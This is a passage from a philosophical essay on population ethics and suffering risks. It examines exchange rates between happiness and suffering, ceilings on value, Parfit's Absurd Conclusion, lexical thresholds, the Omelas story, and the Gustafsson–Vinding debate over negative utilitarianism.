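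In the mostly happy futures that people discuss in connection with s-risks, the majority usually flourishes. Someone could think that 10³⁵ flourishing beings make up for 10²⁵ miserable ones without thinking that 10³⁵ barely good lives would. But a similar problem arises even when the majority flourishes. Suppose 10³⁵ beings live at +10, and someone can raise each of them by a thousandth of a unit by creating 10²⁵ beings at −500. The happy beings gain 10³² units in total and the new ones suffer 5 × 10²⁷, so the change counts as an improvement for any r below 20,000. Many people who accept the original future would balk at creating so much agony for a benefit that nobody would notice.

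Nebel describes philosophers who respond that barely good lives are better than they sound, because the lives of affluent Westerners may be barely worth living. A huge population of such lives might then not be so repugnant. But he points out that this makes a negative version of the problem worse. If those lives are only just above neutral, slightly worse lives are just below it. Adding up welfare then implies that enough of these would be worse than billions of people being tortured from birth to death.

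### Do other theories avoid it?

Another response is that every population theory has some unwelcome implication. Nebel says that the alternatives to adding up welfare have consequences that seem even more implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion, and that no more than a handful of philosophers support any one of them. Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears went further in a 2018 working paper, *Why the Repugnant Conclusion Is Inescapable*, arguing that all the leading theories imply either the Very Repugnant Conclusion or something very similar, and that repugnance no theory can avoid shouldn't count against any of them.

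Average utilitarianism, for example, avoids the original conclusion because the ten billion people at +100 have the higher average. But suppose the 10³⁵ beings at +10 already exist, and there are two options. The first adds 10²⁵ beings at +100. The second adds 10²⁵ beings at −500 and raises everyone else's welfare by a thousandth of a unit. The first option would raise the average by about a hundred-millionth of a unit, while the second would raise it by almost a thousandth, because the hellish lives are a tiny share of the population. An average utilitarian would therefore choose the option with the hellish lives, as would a classical utilitarian.

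This weakens the case for rejecting exchange rates on the grounds that they lead to repugnant conclusions. But it doesn't show that all theories are equally bad, and people who deny that happiness can make up for extreme suffering argue that their views have milder implications. It also doesn't help in choosing between an r of 1 and an r of 100, since both have the same problem.

Nebel thinks we can add up welfare and still avoid the Repugnant Conclusion if we represent each life with more than one number. In a simple version, the first number covers important things such as friendship and knowledge, and the second covers trivial ones such as mild pleasures. To compare two populations, we add up each number separately across all lives. The population with the higher important total is better, and the trivial totals matter only if the important ones are tied.

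Suppose a horrible life scores −1 on the important dimension, a barely good life 0, and an excellent life +1. Ten horrible lives and any number of barely good ones total −10 on that dimension, while ten horrible lives and eleven excellent ones total +1. On this view, a flourishing majority could outweigh a suffering minority, but a majority with barely good lives couldn't, however large it was.

On the simple version of Nebel's view, the tiny benefit to 10³⁵ flourishing beings would no longer justify creating 10²⁵ beings in agony if the benefit were only mild pleasure, but it still might if it made each of their friendships very slightly better. Nebel rejects this version as too extreme, because it implies that even the smallest gain in something important would outweigh any amount of mild pleasure. He develops a less extreme theory from it.

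## When happiness has limited value and suffering does not

The break-even share is the same at every population size only if each additional happy life adds as much value as the one before. Parfit thought most people reject this and believe that the value of having more happy people has an upper limit, which a world of several billion may already have reached. He found a similar limit on the badness of suffering very implausible. If the value of happiness has a limit and the badness of suffering doesn't, any fixed share of sufferers above zero will make a future bad on balance once the population is large enough.

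### How a good future turns bad by growing

Let B be the ceiling, meaning the most suffering that any amount of happiness could make up for. The amount of suffering is N × s × d, as before. Once happiness has reached its ceiling, the future is bad on balance if this amount is greater than B, or in other words if

N > B ÷ (s × d)

Suppose B is 10¹² units, one mind in ten billion suffers, and each sufferer lives one unit below neutral. The future is then bad on balance if it has more than 10²² minds. The value of B is invented, but a higher ceiling would only raise this threshold. If B were a million times higher, the threshold would be 10²⁸ minds.

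Below the ceiling, we can use a simple curve that gives x units of happiness a value of B × x ÷ (x + B). This value is almost exactly x when x is much smaller than B, is half of B when x equals B, and approaches B without reaching it as x grows. The table uses this curve and puts every happy mind one unit above neutral.

| Minds | Sufferers | Value of the happiness | Badness of the suffering | On balance |
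|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 1 | 9.9 × 10⁹ | 1 | Good |
| 10¹⁷ | 10⁷ | just under 10¹² | 10⁷ | As good as it gets |
| 10²² | 10¹² | just under 10¹² | 10¹² | About zero |
| 10³⁵ | 10²⁵ | just under 10¹² | 10²⁵ | Very bad |

The future is best at about 10¹⁷ minds. Beyond that, another ten billion minds add less value than the one sufferer among them takes away, although the future stays good on balance until it is much larger. The last row has the numbers from Althaus and Gloor's example, a future that a classical utilitarian would call enormously good.

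With the same ceiling and curve, the small future in the running example is still worth about +4,900, but the large one is worth about −5 × 10¹⁸. The value turns negative at around 10¹¹ minds, well before happiness nears its ceiling, because the sufferers are in agony and make up 1% of all minds, which is a large share.

The condition can also be written as s > B ÷ (N × d), which has the same form as the smallest share that counts under the absolute test for s-risks, with B in place of k times Earth's past suffering. So on this view, a very large future is bad on balance whenever the amount of suffering in it passes a fixed threshold, no matter how many happy minds it contains.

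### Parfit's Absurd Conclusion

In chapter 18 of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit considers a theory meant to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. On this theory, it is always bad if people are worse off than people might have been. More happiness is also better, but its value within any period has an upper limit, while the badness of suffering has none.

Total value can grow without limit even if the value of each extra life shrinks towards zero. This happens if successive lives add 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. But if each life adds half as much as the one before (1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on), the total never exceeds 2.

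The theory first implies what Parfit calls the Ridiculous Conclusion, that ten billion people living about as well as people do today would be better than a large enough population whose members all live very much better. This follows because even excellent lives contain some intense suffering, and the badness of that suffering adds up without limit while the value of happiness doesn't. Parfit responds by distinguishing suffering in lives that are worth living, which he calls compensated, from suffering in lives that aren't. On this view, it is still bad if someone whose life is worth living suffers more, but adding such a person doesn't make the outcome worse just because their life includes some suffering.

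The choice between counting lives and counting moments matters more if the value of happiness has a ceiling. If we count moments, a large enough future can be bad on balance even if it contains no bad lives.

The repair doesn't help with lives that are bad overall. Parfit imagines an enormous number of extra people on Earth-like planets that have joined the Solar System. Nearly all of them live far better than most people on Earth, but one in every ten billion has a disease that causes suffering and makes his life not worth living. Nobody exploits the people with the disease, and the others do what they can to relieve their suffering. In one outcome, all the extra people live in the same century, and in the other, each group of ten billion lives in a different century. The theory implies that the first outcome would be very bad and the second very good, although both contain the same lives.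 Parfit calls this the Absurd Conclusion and says he can't believe it.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that each good life adds one unit of value until the happiness in a century reaches its limit of 10¹⁰ units, while each sufferer's life subtracts 1,000 units, with no limit. If there are 10¹⁸ extra people, 10⁸ of them suffer, which makes 10¹¹ units of suffering. If everyone lives in one century, the total is 10¹⁰ − 10¹¹, or −9 × 10¹⁰. If they are spread evenly over 10⁸ centuries, each century is worth about 10¹⁰ − 1,000, and the total is almost +10¹⁸.

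Parfit considers whether inequality within a generation might be worse than inequality between generations. But this can't explain the difference, because each group of ten billion has one very unfortunate member in both outcomes.

Defenders of a ceiling can answer by applying it once to the whole of history instead of to each century. Both outcomes then come to −9 × 10¹⁰, so timing no longer matters. But this makes the spread-out future very bad as well, which many people would find harder to accept than the original problem. A history in which all but one of the ten billion people in each century flourish would be worse than nothing if it lasted long enough.

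A single ceiling also has the odd result that two futures can each be good on their own but bad together. With the numbers from the first table, a region of space with 6 × 10²¹ minds is worth 10¹² − 6 × 10¹¹, or +4 × 10¹¹. Two such regions that never affect each other are together worth 10¹² − 1.2 × 10¹², or −2 × 10¹¹.

Parfit can't accept a limit on the badness of suffering, so he also rejects a limit on the value of happiness and looks for another way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. One option is a "Valueless Level". Lives below this level may be worth living for the people who live them, but adding more of them doesn't make the outcome better. Lives above it add value without limit, so a flourishing majority can again outweigh a tiny suffering minority, however large the population is.

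This view has problems too. If everyone except the one in ten billion lives just below the Valueless Level, a large enough future is worse than no future. And a huge population just above the level can be better than ten billion people with a very high quality of life. Raising the level makes the second result easier to accept and the first harder. Parfit's other option, on which no number of mediocre lives could be as good as one blissful life, has similar results, which he calls implausible. He says he hasn't wholly solved the problem.

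### Counting goods and bads separately

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how hard it would be to reach a "mostly great" future. They put extinction at 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly achieve at 1, and count a future as mostly great if it scores above 0.5. Getting such a future for certain would therefore be better than flipping a coin between the best one and extinction.

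Their case for taking a ceiling seriously uses the example of a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion wonderfully happy people are alive at any time and suffering is minimal. This utopia is confined to the Solar System, but humanity could affect about 10²² stars. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction the only other outcome, is worth vastly more than a guarantee of this utopia. A ceiling avoids that conclusion if the utopia's value is already a good part of the way to it.

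The effect of a ceiling on a mixed future depends on when we apply it. We can subtract the bads from the goods and apply the ceiling to the difference, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call joint aggregation. Or we can value goods and bads separately, then combine the results. For example, a future might have 1,000 units of good and 100 of bad, valued using the same curve as before with a ceiling of 10.

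| Method | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 900 units of net good, with the ceiling applied | +9.9 |
| Separate, with equal limits on good and bad | 9.9 − 9.1 | +0.8 |
| Separate, with a limit on good only | 9.9 − 100 | −90.1 |

A ceiling on happiness lets a small minority of sufferers make a huge future bad only under separate aggregation, which all the calculations above assumed. Under joint aggregation, the result has the same sign as it would without a ceiling, so the ordinary break-even share applies.

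Moorhouse and MacAskill think separate aggregation is the more natural method, and they show how demanding it is even when good and bad have equal limits. Suppose common-sense utopia, around one star, gets at least halfway to the ceiling, and a civilisation around all 10²² stars devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things. That is one star system's worth of bads, so the badness is at least halfway to its own limit. Even if the goods are at their ceiling, the future doesn't count as mostly great. They describe someone with this view as "obsessively concerned with eliminating bads". A footnote in *Better Futures*, the Forethought series that includes the essay, puts the world's wealth at $400 trillion, and one part in 10²² of that is about four millionths of a cent.

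A score just under 0.5 is still far above zero, so such a tiny share does not make the future worse than extinction. To get below zero, we also have to remove the limit on bads. If one star system's worth of bads lowers the score by at least half of the ceiling, and each further one lowers it by as much again, then anything more than two is enough to outweigh an entire universe of goods. That is two in 10²² of the universe's resources. The share of minds could be quite different if bad lives take more or fewer resources to run than good ones.

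### Whose happiness uses up the ceiling?

These results assume that the ceiling applies only to what humanity and its successors add. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider it more natural to apply a ceiling to the universe as a whole, which may contain a vast number of other civilisations. Humanity would then add only a small share of the total happiness. If value rises smoothly with happiness, it rises almost in a straight line over a small enough range, so each extra happy life would add nearly the same value as the last.

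The future's size then cancels out again, but the exchange rate depends on how much happiness exists elsewhere. On the curve used above, if happiness elsewhere already totals nine times B, an extra unit of happiness adds only a hundredth of a unit of value. If suffering still counts in full, this is equivalent to an exchange rate of 100, so the break-even share is just under 1% when happiness and suffering are equally intense. If happiness elsewhere totals 99 times B, the exchange rate is 10,000. It seems wrong that whether a future is good or bad could depend on how many happy aliens there are.

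A ceiling on only humanity's contribution avoids this problem, but it can lead someone to prefer one gamble to another even though the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value.

Joint aggregation has a problem that Moorhouse and MacAskill call scale tipping. If the goods and bads across millions of galaxies cancel exactly, the whole is no better than extinction, but adding one common-sense utopia around a single star makes the total mostly great. They find it strange that such a small addition could make so much difference.

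A reader of the essay suggested using Ng's compromise between total and average utilitarianism when average welfare is positive, and the total alone when it is negative. This avoids scale tipping, since one more happy star system barely changes the average of a million galaxies. The share of sufferers at which a future turns bad also no longer depends on the future's size, because the result always has the same sign as the average.

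The same reader objected to separate aggregation because it is hard to say whether the units should be moments, lives or galaxies. The objection is serious because a galaxy with a few sufferers could count as one large good, or as a huge number of goods plus some bads that have no limit, and the choice might determine whether the future was better than extinction. Parfit's distinction between compensated and uncompensated suffering in effect makes lives the units, but he introduced it because the alternative had ridiculous results.

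One of the essay's authors granted that the reader's proposal avoids scale tipping, but replied that it would probably make early extinction look very good in expectation. The same is true of most views with a limit on good and none on bad. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrations, the best feasible future is worth +1 and the worst is worth −10,000, so a chance of about one in 10,000 of the worst would cancel out an otherwise certain best. (They add that extinction might not look so good if aliens would settle this part of the universe instead and do worse.)

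### Is the asymmetry justified?

The usual argument against a limit on suffering is that torture is just as bad for the victim even if others have already endured it. But a happy life is also just as good for the person living it even if others are happy, so this argument seems to count against both limits or neither.

Parfit suggests that defenders of the ceiling can distinguish the value a life has for the person who lives it from the value it adds to the outcome, and say that only the second is limited. This makes the ceiling coherent, but it doesn't explain why the badness that suffering adds to the outcome couldn't be limited too. Defenders might add that nobody misses out if a happy person is never created, whereas every sufferer is someone for whom things go badly. This better explains the asymmetry, but it suggests that extra happy lives never add value, rather than that they add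 a lot at first and almost nothing later.

Variety provides a more direct reason for a ceiling. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on joint work with Christian Tarsney, compares a world of very different excellent lives with one that contains only copies of the best life. MacAskill finds the varied world better, although the copies have more total welfare. He proposes that an experience adds less value the more similar experiences there are. Because possible variety is limited, total value has an upper limit.

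In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, a reader asked why diminishing value should lead to a hard ceiling, when a logarithm also flattens out but never stops rising. The reader conceded that this brings back the Repugnant Conclusion, with far larger numbers. Large futures can also still turn bad with a logarithm, because the value of the next happy life eventually falls close to zero while the badness of the next miserable one doesn't. If we replace the curve in the first table with B × ln(1 + x ÷ B), a future with one sufferer in ten billion turns bad at about 2.6 × 10²³ minds instead of 10²².

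MacAskill now also has doubts about counting suffering without limit. If happiness has limited value and suffering does not, then for any amount of suffering, there is a worse outcome with far more blissful lives and a large enough number of lives just below neutral. Classical utilitarians accept something similar, but for them even more bliss could make up for the slightly bad lives, which is impossible if the value of happiness has a ceiling. He also has the intuition that a hell with many different tortures is worse than one with copies of a single torture, though he admits this is less clear than his intuition about happy lives.

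His default is therefore to treat happiness and suffering alike, with a limit on each, which leads to what he calls the "cheap suffering" problem. Suppose 10²⁰ similar minds are already miserable, one unit below neutral, and the badness of their suffering follows the curve in the first table. Adding another 10²⁰ makes the outcome only 5,000 units worse, about as much as the ten miserable minds in the small future would if nobody else were suffering. A modest amount of new happiness could make up for it. Forethought's draft calls the view's handling of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it, though MacAskill thinks every alternative has some extremely implausible implication too. He and Moorhouse had rejected any meaningful limit on badness for much the same reason eight months earlier, in *No Easy Eutopia*.

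A limit on the badness of suffering can permit someone to create 10²⁰ miserable minds for a trivial benefit. This result seems to me too common among such limits to dismiss as a technicality, and it is worse than Parfit's Absurd Conclusion, which involves a strange judgment about when people live. It is a good reason to reject a limit on the badness of suffering, but it doesn't support a limit on the value of happiness.

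A limit on how bad suffering can be wouldn't necessarily make a large, mostly happy future good. If the limits on goodness and badness are equal and goods and bads are counted separately, the value of any mixed future approaches zero as it grows, whether the sufferers are half of all minds or one in ten billion. If the limit on badness is ten times the limit on goodness, the value approaches −9 times the limit on goodness. MacAskill thinks it natural for the limit on badness to be larger. On his view, though, suffering would also have to be varied to approach that limit, so 10²⁵ copies of one miserable digital mind might count for less than far fewer people who each suffer in their own way.

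## Views on which happiness cannot make up for extreme suffering

If the value of happiness has a ceiling, a future is bad on balance only once its suffering exceeds that ceiling. Some people hold the stronger view that no amount of happiness could make up for even one life of extreme suffering. On that view, if the agony in the running example counts as extreme, the small future is bad on balance, and would be even with a trillion happy minds for each sufferer.

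Some of these people deny that happiness has any value of its own. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comparing repugnant conclusions*, Magnus Vinding defines minimalist views as those on which the only positive value is the reduction of bads, such as suffering or unmet needs. The best-known example is negative utilitarianism. The strong form that Knutsson and Vinding describe is impartial and aims only to minimise suffering or ill-being. On this view, the 990 happy minds in the small future count for no more than 990 neutral ones would, unless they help somebody who suffers.

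Others think happiness is valuable, but that no amount of it can make up for suffering beyond a "lexical threshold". "Lexical" refers to dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, calls one good lexically superior to another if some amount of the first is better than any amount of the second. A lexical threshold extends this idea to suffering and happiness. Milder suffering stays below the threshold, so happiness can outweigh it, and the galaxy-wide utopia with headaches can be a wonderful future on this view. A negative utilitarian would consider that utopia worse than an empty universe, and slightly worse with each headache.

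In 2013 Tomasik came to think that happiness has no intrinsic value. By 2022 he again gave it a tiny amount of value, while believing that even vast quantities of intense happiness can't outweigh extreme suffering. The philosopher Clark Wolf also accepts that pleasure has positive value. But according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering*, he denies that pleasure is a true opposite that could cancel out suffering.

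Finally, someone can object to making some individuals suffer for the benefit of others without having a theory of how happiness and suffering add up. They object to what people do, so they could still think that the resulting world is good on balance.

### Three objections to Omelas

Le Guin's story about Omelas, the happy city that depends on one child's misery, can support any of these positions, because readers object to it for different reasons. She took the idea from an 1891 essay by William James, as Case notes in *Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones who Walk Away from Omelas"*. James imagined millions of people who are permanently happy on condition that one "lost soul on the far-off edge of things" lives in lonely torture.

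One objection is that the arrangement is unfair. Tomasik describes readers who think it wrong for one child to suffer for everyone else, but who would accept a city where each person suffered a little for their own greater joy. But unfairness can't be the whole problem, because a city where everyone was as miserable as the child would be perfectly equal and much worse.

Another is that the citizens use the child. Case connects this with Immanuel Kant, who thought it absolutely wrong to treat people as mere instruments. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, thinks it best explains why readers sympathise with the citizens who leave. Since the child goes on suffering after they leave, walking away makes more sense as a refusal to be complicit than as an attempt to improve the world.

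A third objection is that no amount of joy could make up for misery like the child's. To test this, Mogensen imagines that the child lives in a far-off country and that the happiness of Omelas doesn't depend on her suffering, although rescuing her would destroy the city. His reaction then changes, and he doesn't find it intuitively wrong to let her suffering continue. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld, discussing James's version, says that he still has the same reaction when nobody uses the sufferer as a means.

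Changing the story in other ways also helps to separate the objections.

| Version of the story | Is it unfair? | Does it use a victim? | Is there misery beyond a lexical threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Guin's original | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the child's life is bad enough |
| The child suffers in a distant country, unconnected to the city | Yes | No | Same as the original |
| An adult freely volunteers to take the child's place | Arguably not | Arguably not | Same as the original |
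| Every citizen agrees to spend one day in the room | No | No | Only if one day can be bad enough |

The scenarios that worry people in this field differ in the same ways. A civilisation that forces digital workers to suffer for its comfort is like the original Omelas. One that spreads wildlife to other planets and neglects the animals is closer to Mogensen's distant child, because the animals' suffering needn't benefit anybody. An objection to using victims for others' benefit applies much more clearly to the workers than to the animals, while a lexical threshold applies equally to both if their suffering is equally severe.

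### Is space colonisation worse than Omelas?

Tomasik argues that anyone who finds Omelas repugnant, for whatever reason, should reconsider their support for space colonisation. He doesn't think people can ever make the risk of a terrible future low enough, and he expects the future to have a far higher ratio of suffering to happiness than Omelas. He also thinks there is a nontrivial chance that suffering will exceed happiness.

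This is a claim about the futures Tomasik thinks likely, and it isn't true of all the futures in this literature. In Althaus and Gloor's example, one being in ten billion is unhappy. Omelas would need ten billion citizens for its one child to be such a small share. (The amount of suffering is another matter, since their example has 10²⁵ victims.)

A natural reply is that the happiness of Omelas depends on the child's misery, while a spacefaring civilisation might eliminate suffering and lose nothing by it. Case mentions vaccines, which seem justified even when a few people will predictably react badly. The vaccine would work without those reactions, and suffering in space might be a similar side effect. Tomasik anticipates this reply, saying that the citizens of Omelas don't want the child to suffer either, but they can't have their paradise without it, just as humanity can't have its paradise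 without some probability of massive suffering.

His answer is convincing only for the part of the risk that nobody can remove. Suppose colonisation carries a 10% chance of astronomical suffering, and better safeguards would cut this to 1%. The nine percentage points that safeguards would remove are a reason to colonise more carefully. The remaining 1% resembles the child in the room, because people must either accept it or give up the good future.

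Vaccines also differ from colonisation in a way that supports Tomasik's position. People who take a vaccine usually accept the risk for their own benefit. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, points out that a very good long-term future and a very bad one would probably contain different individuals. If the bad one comes about, its victims will have borne a risk for the sake of other people who never existed.

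Knutsson finds it especially hard to justify risking someone's extreme suffering without their consent for somebody else's gain. He finds it harder still when the gain is a "pure benefit", one that doesn't reduce anything bad. He compares two drivers who endanger pedestrians by speeding. One is taking an injured person to hospital to prevent chronic pain, and the other wants only to make somebody's pleasure more intense. Only the first seems justified, even if the risk to pedestrians is the same.

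Consent alone can't settle the matter, because future people can't consent to anything, including a decision to stay on Earth. But Knutsson draws the moderate conclusion that people who want to fill the future with happiness should favour measures, such as preventing the worst global conflicts, that also reduce the risk of severe suffering or at least don't increase it.

### An argument for a lexical threshold

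Mogensen shows that five fairly plausible premises together imply a lexical threshold. He doesn't claim that people should accept it, and much of his paper is about how they could avoid it. He writes of "tortured" lives, which are extremely bad, and "lousy" lives, which are almost but not quite worth living. In plain words, the premises are:

- Of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other (completeness).
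- If one population is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third (transitivity).
- Adding the same unaffected people to two populations doesn't change which is better (separability).
- Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lousy lives.
- However many good lives someone adds to a population, adding enough bad lives along with them makes the outcome worse, even if the bad lives are only lousy.

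The fourth premise allows that it might take ten billion tortured lives to be worse than any number of lousy ones. Mogensen first shows that a single tortured life must be enough. If one tortured life were no worse than, say, a million lousy lives, then by separability and transitivity, two tortured lives would be no worse than two million lousy ones, and ten billion would be no worse than 10¹⁶, which contradicts the premise.

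By the fifth premise, some number of lousy lives would outweigh any given number of good lives. One tortured life is worse than all those lousy lives, so it outweighs the good lives too. Adding one tortured life therefore makes things worse, no matter how many good lives come with it.

Classical utilitarians, and anyone else who adds up welfare with a finite exchange rate, reject the fourth premise because they think that enough lousy lives would be worse than ten billion lives of agony. Philosophers call this the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, and many find it very hard to believe. But someone who already doubts lexical thresholds has good reason to doubt the fourth premise, since it implies that one kind of suffering is worse than any amount of a milder kind. The argument shows how easily a threshold between two kinds of suffering leads to one between suffering and happiness.

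Mogensen can't take seriously giving up transitivity. Giving up separability invites Parfit's Egyptology objection, that the right choice could depend on people whom nobody can affect. He finds it more plausible that completeness is false, meaning that some populations are neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as each other. Even without completeness, the other premises imply that there is some number of tortured lives that no amount of happiness could make up for. This weaker result is enough for a future with 10²⁵ victims to be a suffering catastrophe, unless the number required is enormous.

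Mogensen also considers rejecting the fifth premise. Perhaps some lives are so good that adding them could justify adding any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living. Someone who believed this could care a great deal about preventing agony without thinking agony outweighs all possible happiness.

### An hour of torture

*Pessimism about the Future* defends a threshold more directly. Its example is an hour of severe torture by electric shock, with terror, humiliation and despair as well as physical pain. The paper argues only that it is as reasonable to think that no amount of pleasure could counterbalance such an hour as to think that some amount could. Knowledge, friendship and beauty might not be enough either.

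The paper considers a choice between a painless death now and a happy life of any finite length that includes an hour of torture. Choosing death seems reasonable if the hour comes all at once. But if its 3,600 seconds are spread far apart over a very long life, refusing that life looks like a mistake, even though it contains just as many seconds of agony. A defender of the threshold can insist that the two lives are equally bad, or argue that an unbroken hour is worse because it includes dread of the next few minutes. The second answer seems better, but it makes the threshold depend on how the moments of suffering relate to each other as well as on how intense they are.

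In another thought experiment, a perfectly informed and self-interested person will live through every life in a future, one after another. If this person would refuse 70 years of the worst possible torture no matter how much happiness followed, and if what is good for someone who lives every life is also good for the world, then there is some suffering that no amount of happiness can make up for. Many people would probably refuse, since nearly half of those in Tomasik's survey turned down even a minute of extreme suffering.

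Nobody can picture "any amount" of happiness. A person may feel just as sure about refusing 10¹⁰ years of bliss as about refusing 10⁵⁰, even though the second offer is 10⁴⁰ times as large. Refusing both fits a lexical threshold, but it also fits a very high exchange rate combined with a poor feel for large numbers.

Few people can picture the torture properly either. *Pessimism about the Future* suggests that torture victims are better placed to judge, and speculates that more of them would accept the threshold. But memory is unreliable here too. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick found it much easier to recall the unpleasantness of expecting seasickness than the nausea itself. The paper also notes that people who have survived torture and expect no more are more likely to call their lives worthwhile than those with more torture ahead, even if both groups' lives contain similar amounts of torture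 and happiness.

### Small steps from torture to a pinprick

The best-known objection to lexical thresholds is that torture and trivial pain lie at opposite ends of a continuous range. Suppose one person is in agony. It seems worse for 100,000 people to suffer 1% less intensely, because each of them suffers only slightly less and there are so many more of them. Each repetition of this step also seems to make things worse.

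After 1,375 steps, the suffering is less than a millionth as intense as at the start and affects 10⁶⁸⁷⁵ people. If every step makes things worse, then by transitivity these very mild pains are together worse than the original agony. Anyone who thinks one person's agony is worse than any number of mild pains must therefore say that at least one step doesn't make things worse. At that step, reducing the intensity by 1% matters more than multiplying the number of victims by 100,000.

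*Pessimism about the Future* replies by comparing agony to baldness. Nobody can say how many hairs a head must lose to become bald, but a completely smooth head is still bald. Similarly, an hour of torture is agonising and an hour of pain from a hangnail isn't, even if nobody can say where agony begins. This is a good answer to the complaint that people can't locate the threshold, but it does less to explain why such a small difference in intensity could matter so much.

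Another reply is that the change needn't be sudden. Suppose the threshold is at intensity 100, and the happiness needed to make up for suffering of intensity x is x ÷ (100 − x). Suffering at intensity 50 then requires one unit of happiness, at 99 it requires 99 units, and at 99.99 it requires 9,999. At 100, no finite amount is enough. The required happiness rises smoothly towards infinity, so the threshold looks less arbitrary. But the problem remains, because one person suffering at intensity 100 is still worse than any number of people suffering at 99.99.

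Defenders can also give up completeness and accept that some outcomes aren't precisely comparable, however much anyone knows about them. Some steps might then make things neither better nor worse, and no single step would have to be the point where a slightly milder pain becomes preferable no matter how many people suffer it.

### A near-perfect paradise or a small hell

Negative utilitarians who add up suffering don't need a threshold, but they must accept that enough mild pains can outweigh torture, even when the people with mild pains are otherwise blissfully happy. The commenter who preferred prioritarianism to suffering per head gave an extreme example. Seven billion people are tortured in one world, while in another an unimaginably large number of people enjoy lifelong bliss except for a single pinprick each. If the second population is large enough, its total suffering is greater,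 so a negative utilitarian of this kind must prefer the world of torture.

The second population needn't be as large as in the commenter's example. If each life of torture is as bad as a trillion pinpricks, the tortured world contains 7 × 10²¹ pinpricks' worth of suffering. A blissful population of 10³⁵, the size of Althaus and Gloor's example, would have more than ten trillion times as much suffering if each person felt one pinprick.

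Vinding agrees that choosing the small hell is unacceptable, but blames the assumption that mild pains can add up to something worse than extreme suffering. A minimalist who gives lexical priority to extreme suffering prefers the near-perfect paradise. This answers the objection, but the view then faces the problem about small steps.

He also thinks the pinprick example makes the objection look stronger than it is. A pinprick is a stimulus, and it might make someone in bliss slightly less happy without making them suffer. If their happiness drops from +100 to +90 for a moment, a negative utilitarian has nothing to object to. The example should specify a moment that is bad overall, perhaps at −1 between moments at +100. If each moment of consciousness counts as a separate person, the paradise then contains an enormous number of victims. That clarification is fair, but the objection is still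 strong when the victims' only misfortune is a moment at −1.

Vinding argues that classical utilitarianism has a worse implication. Suppose everyone in a vast population is as happy as possible, at +100, except for a brief moment at +99. A classical utilitarian would create a smaller population of people in hell if this raised all those moments to +100. The negative utilitarian at least accepts torture to prevent suffering, whereas here nobody would suffer if the hell were not created. Both conclusions are hard to accept, and someone who finds them equally repugnant has little reason to prefer either theory.

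### Gustafsson's counterexamples and Vinding's reply

In *Against negative utilitarianism*, Gustafsson (2022) grants that many familiar objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts against classical utilitarianism, and he tries to find one that doesn't. Vinding published a response the next day, and the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* presents both sides' arguments.

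In Gustafsson's main example, the same people exist in both outcomes. In outcome A, everyone enjoys a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In outcome B, one person is tortured for a century and everyone else lives a century without pleasure or pain. If the population is large enough, a negative utilitarian who adds up mild pains must choose B. Yet A seems better for everyone, and it is more equal and contains no torture.

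The same people exist either way, so a negative utilitarian can't respond that happy people lose nothing if they are never created. Everyone in B misses a century of bliss. Vinding points out that some Epicureans and Buddhists would deny that this is a loss, because they consider a life without pain at least as good as a blissful life with some. Their view is consistent, but it requires believing that a century of neutral experience is better for a person than a century of bliss and a pinprick.

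Vinding's stronger reply is again that lexical versions of negative utilitarianism choose A, since they count one person's torture as worse than any number of pinpricks. He adds that classical utilitarians may get this case right only by accident. Without the bliss, A becomes a century of neutral experience followed by a minor pain for everyone. A classical utilitarian would then choose B, with its century of torture, if enough people could avoid the minor pain.

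He also gives his own counterexample. In one outcome, everyone has a century of neutral experience. In the other, one person suffers a century of torture, while everyone else has 50 years of torture, 50 years of equally intense pleasure and then one tiny extra pleasure. Under classical utilitarianism, the 50 years of torture and 50 years of intense pleasure cancel out, so with enough people the tiny pleasures outweigh the one person's century of torture and make the second outcome better.

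This is a disturbing result, and many people would probably refuse such a life, judging by how much more happiness than suffering Caviola and colleagues' participants wanted. But Vinding's case differs from Gustafsson's, because a classical utilitarian would say that everyone except the one victim gains from the second outcome, while in Gustafsson's case everybody loses by ordinary judgment. In reply to a similar example with much milder pains and pleasures, Gustafsson says that if the pleasures are as intense as the pains, most people should be willing to trade one for the other. Vinding thinks this assumes the point in dispute.

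Gustafsson gives a separate counterexample to lexical views. In outcome C, everyone has a century of pure bliss, but one person then has the briefest and mildest pain that counts as severe. In outcome D, everyone has a century of pain just below that level. On a strict lexical view, D is better because it contains no severe pain.

Vinding describes how someone who accepts an abrupt threshold could defend this choice. If the threshold lies between mild discomfort and genuine pain, D contains only a century of mild discomfort for everyone. That makes the choice less shocking, but a view with such a low threshold would give absolute priority to preventing ordinary pains, and most people find lexical views plausible only for agony. If the threshold is high, everyone in D suffers for a century at an intensity only slightly below torture. Vinding also says that views with no sharp threshold avoid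 the counterexample. This seems right, since on those views such a small difference in severity need not always decide the matter.

He adds that almost every theory has an abrupt threshold. For a classical utilitarian, one barely perceptible pain matters more than any number of neutral experiences. But a threshold between no pain and some pain is more natural than one between a pain and a slightly worse pain.

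### Priorities among futures with extreme suffering

Mogensen thinks the most serious problem with a lexical threshold is that it seems to make human extinction desirable. If future generations are virtually certain to include at least one life beyond the threshold, then on this view it would be better if nobody else ever lived. He gives two reasons why this objection is weaker than the similar one against negative utilitarianism. The threshold might be so extreme that people can't be confident anyone will ever live a life beyond it, and a ranking of populations doesn't by itself determine what anyone should do. A person could accept the threshold and still think it seriously wrong to kill people or to impose extinction on those who don't consent.

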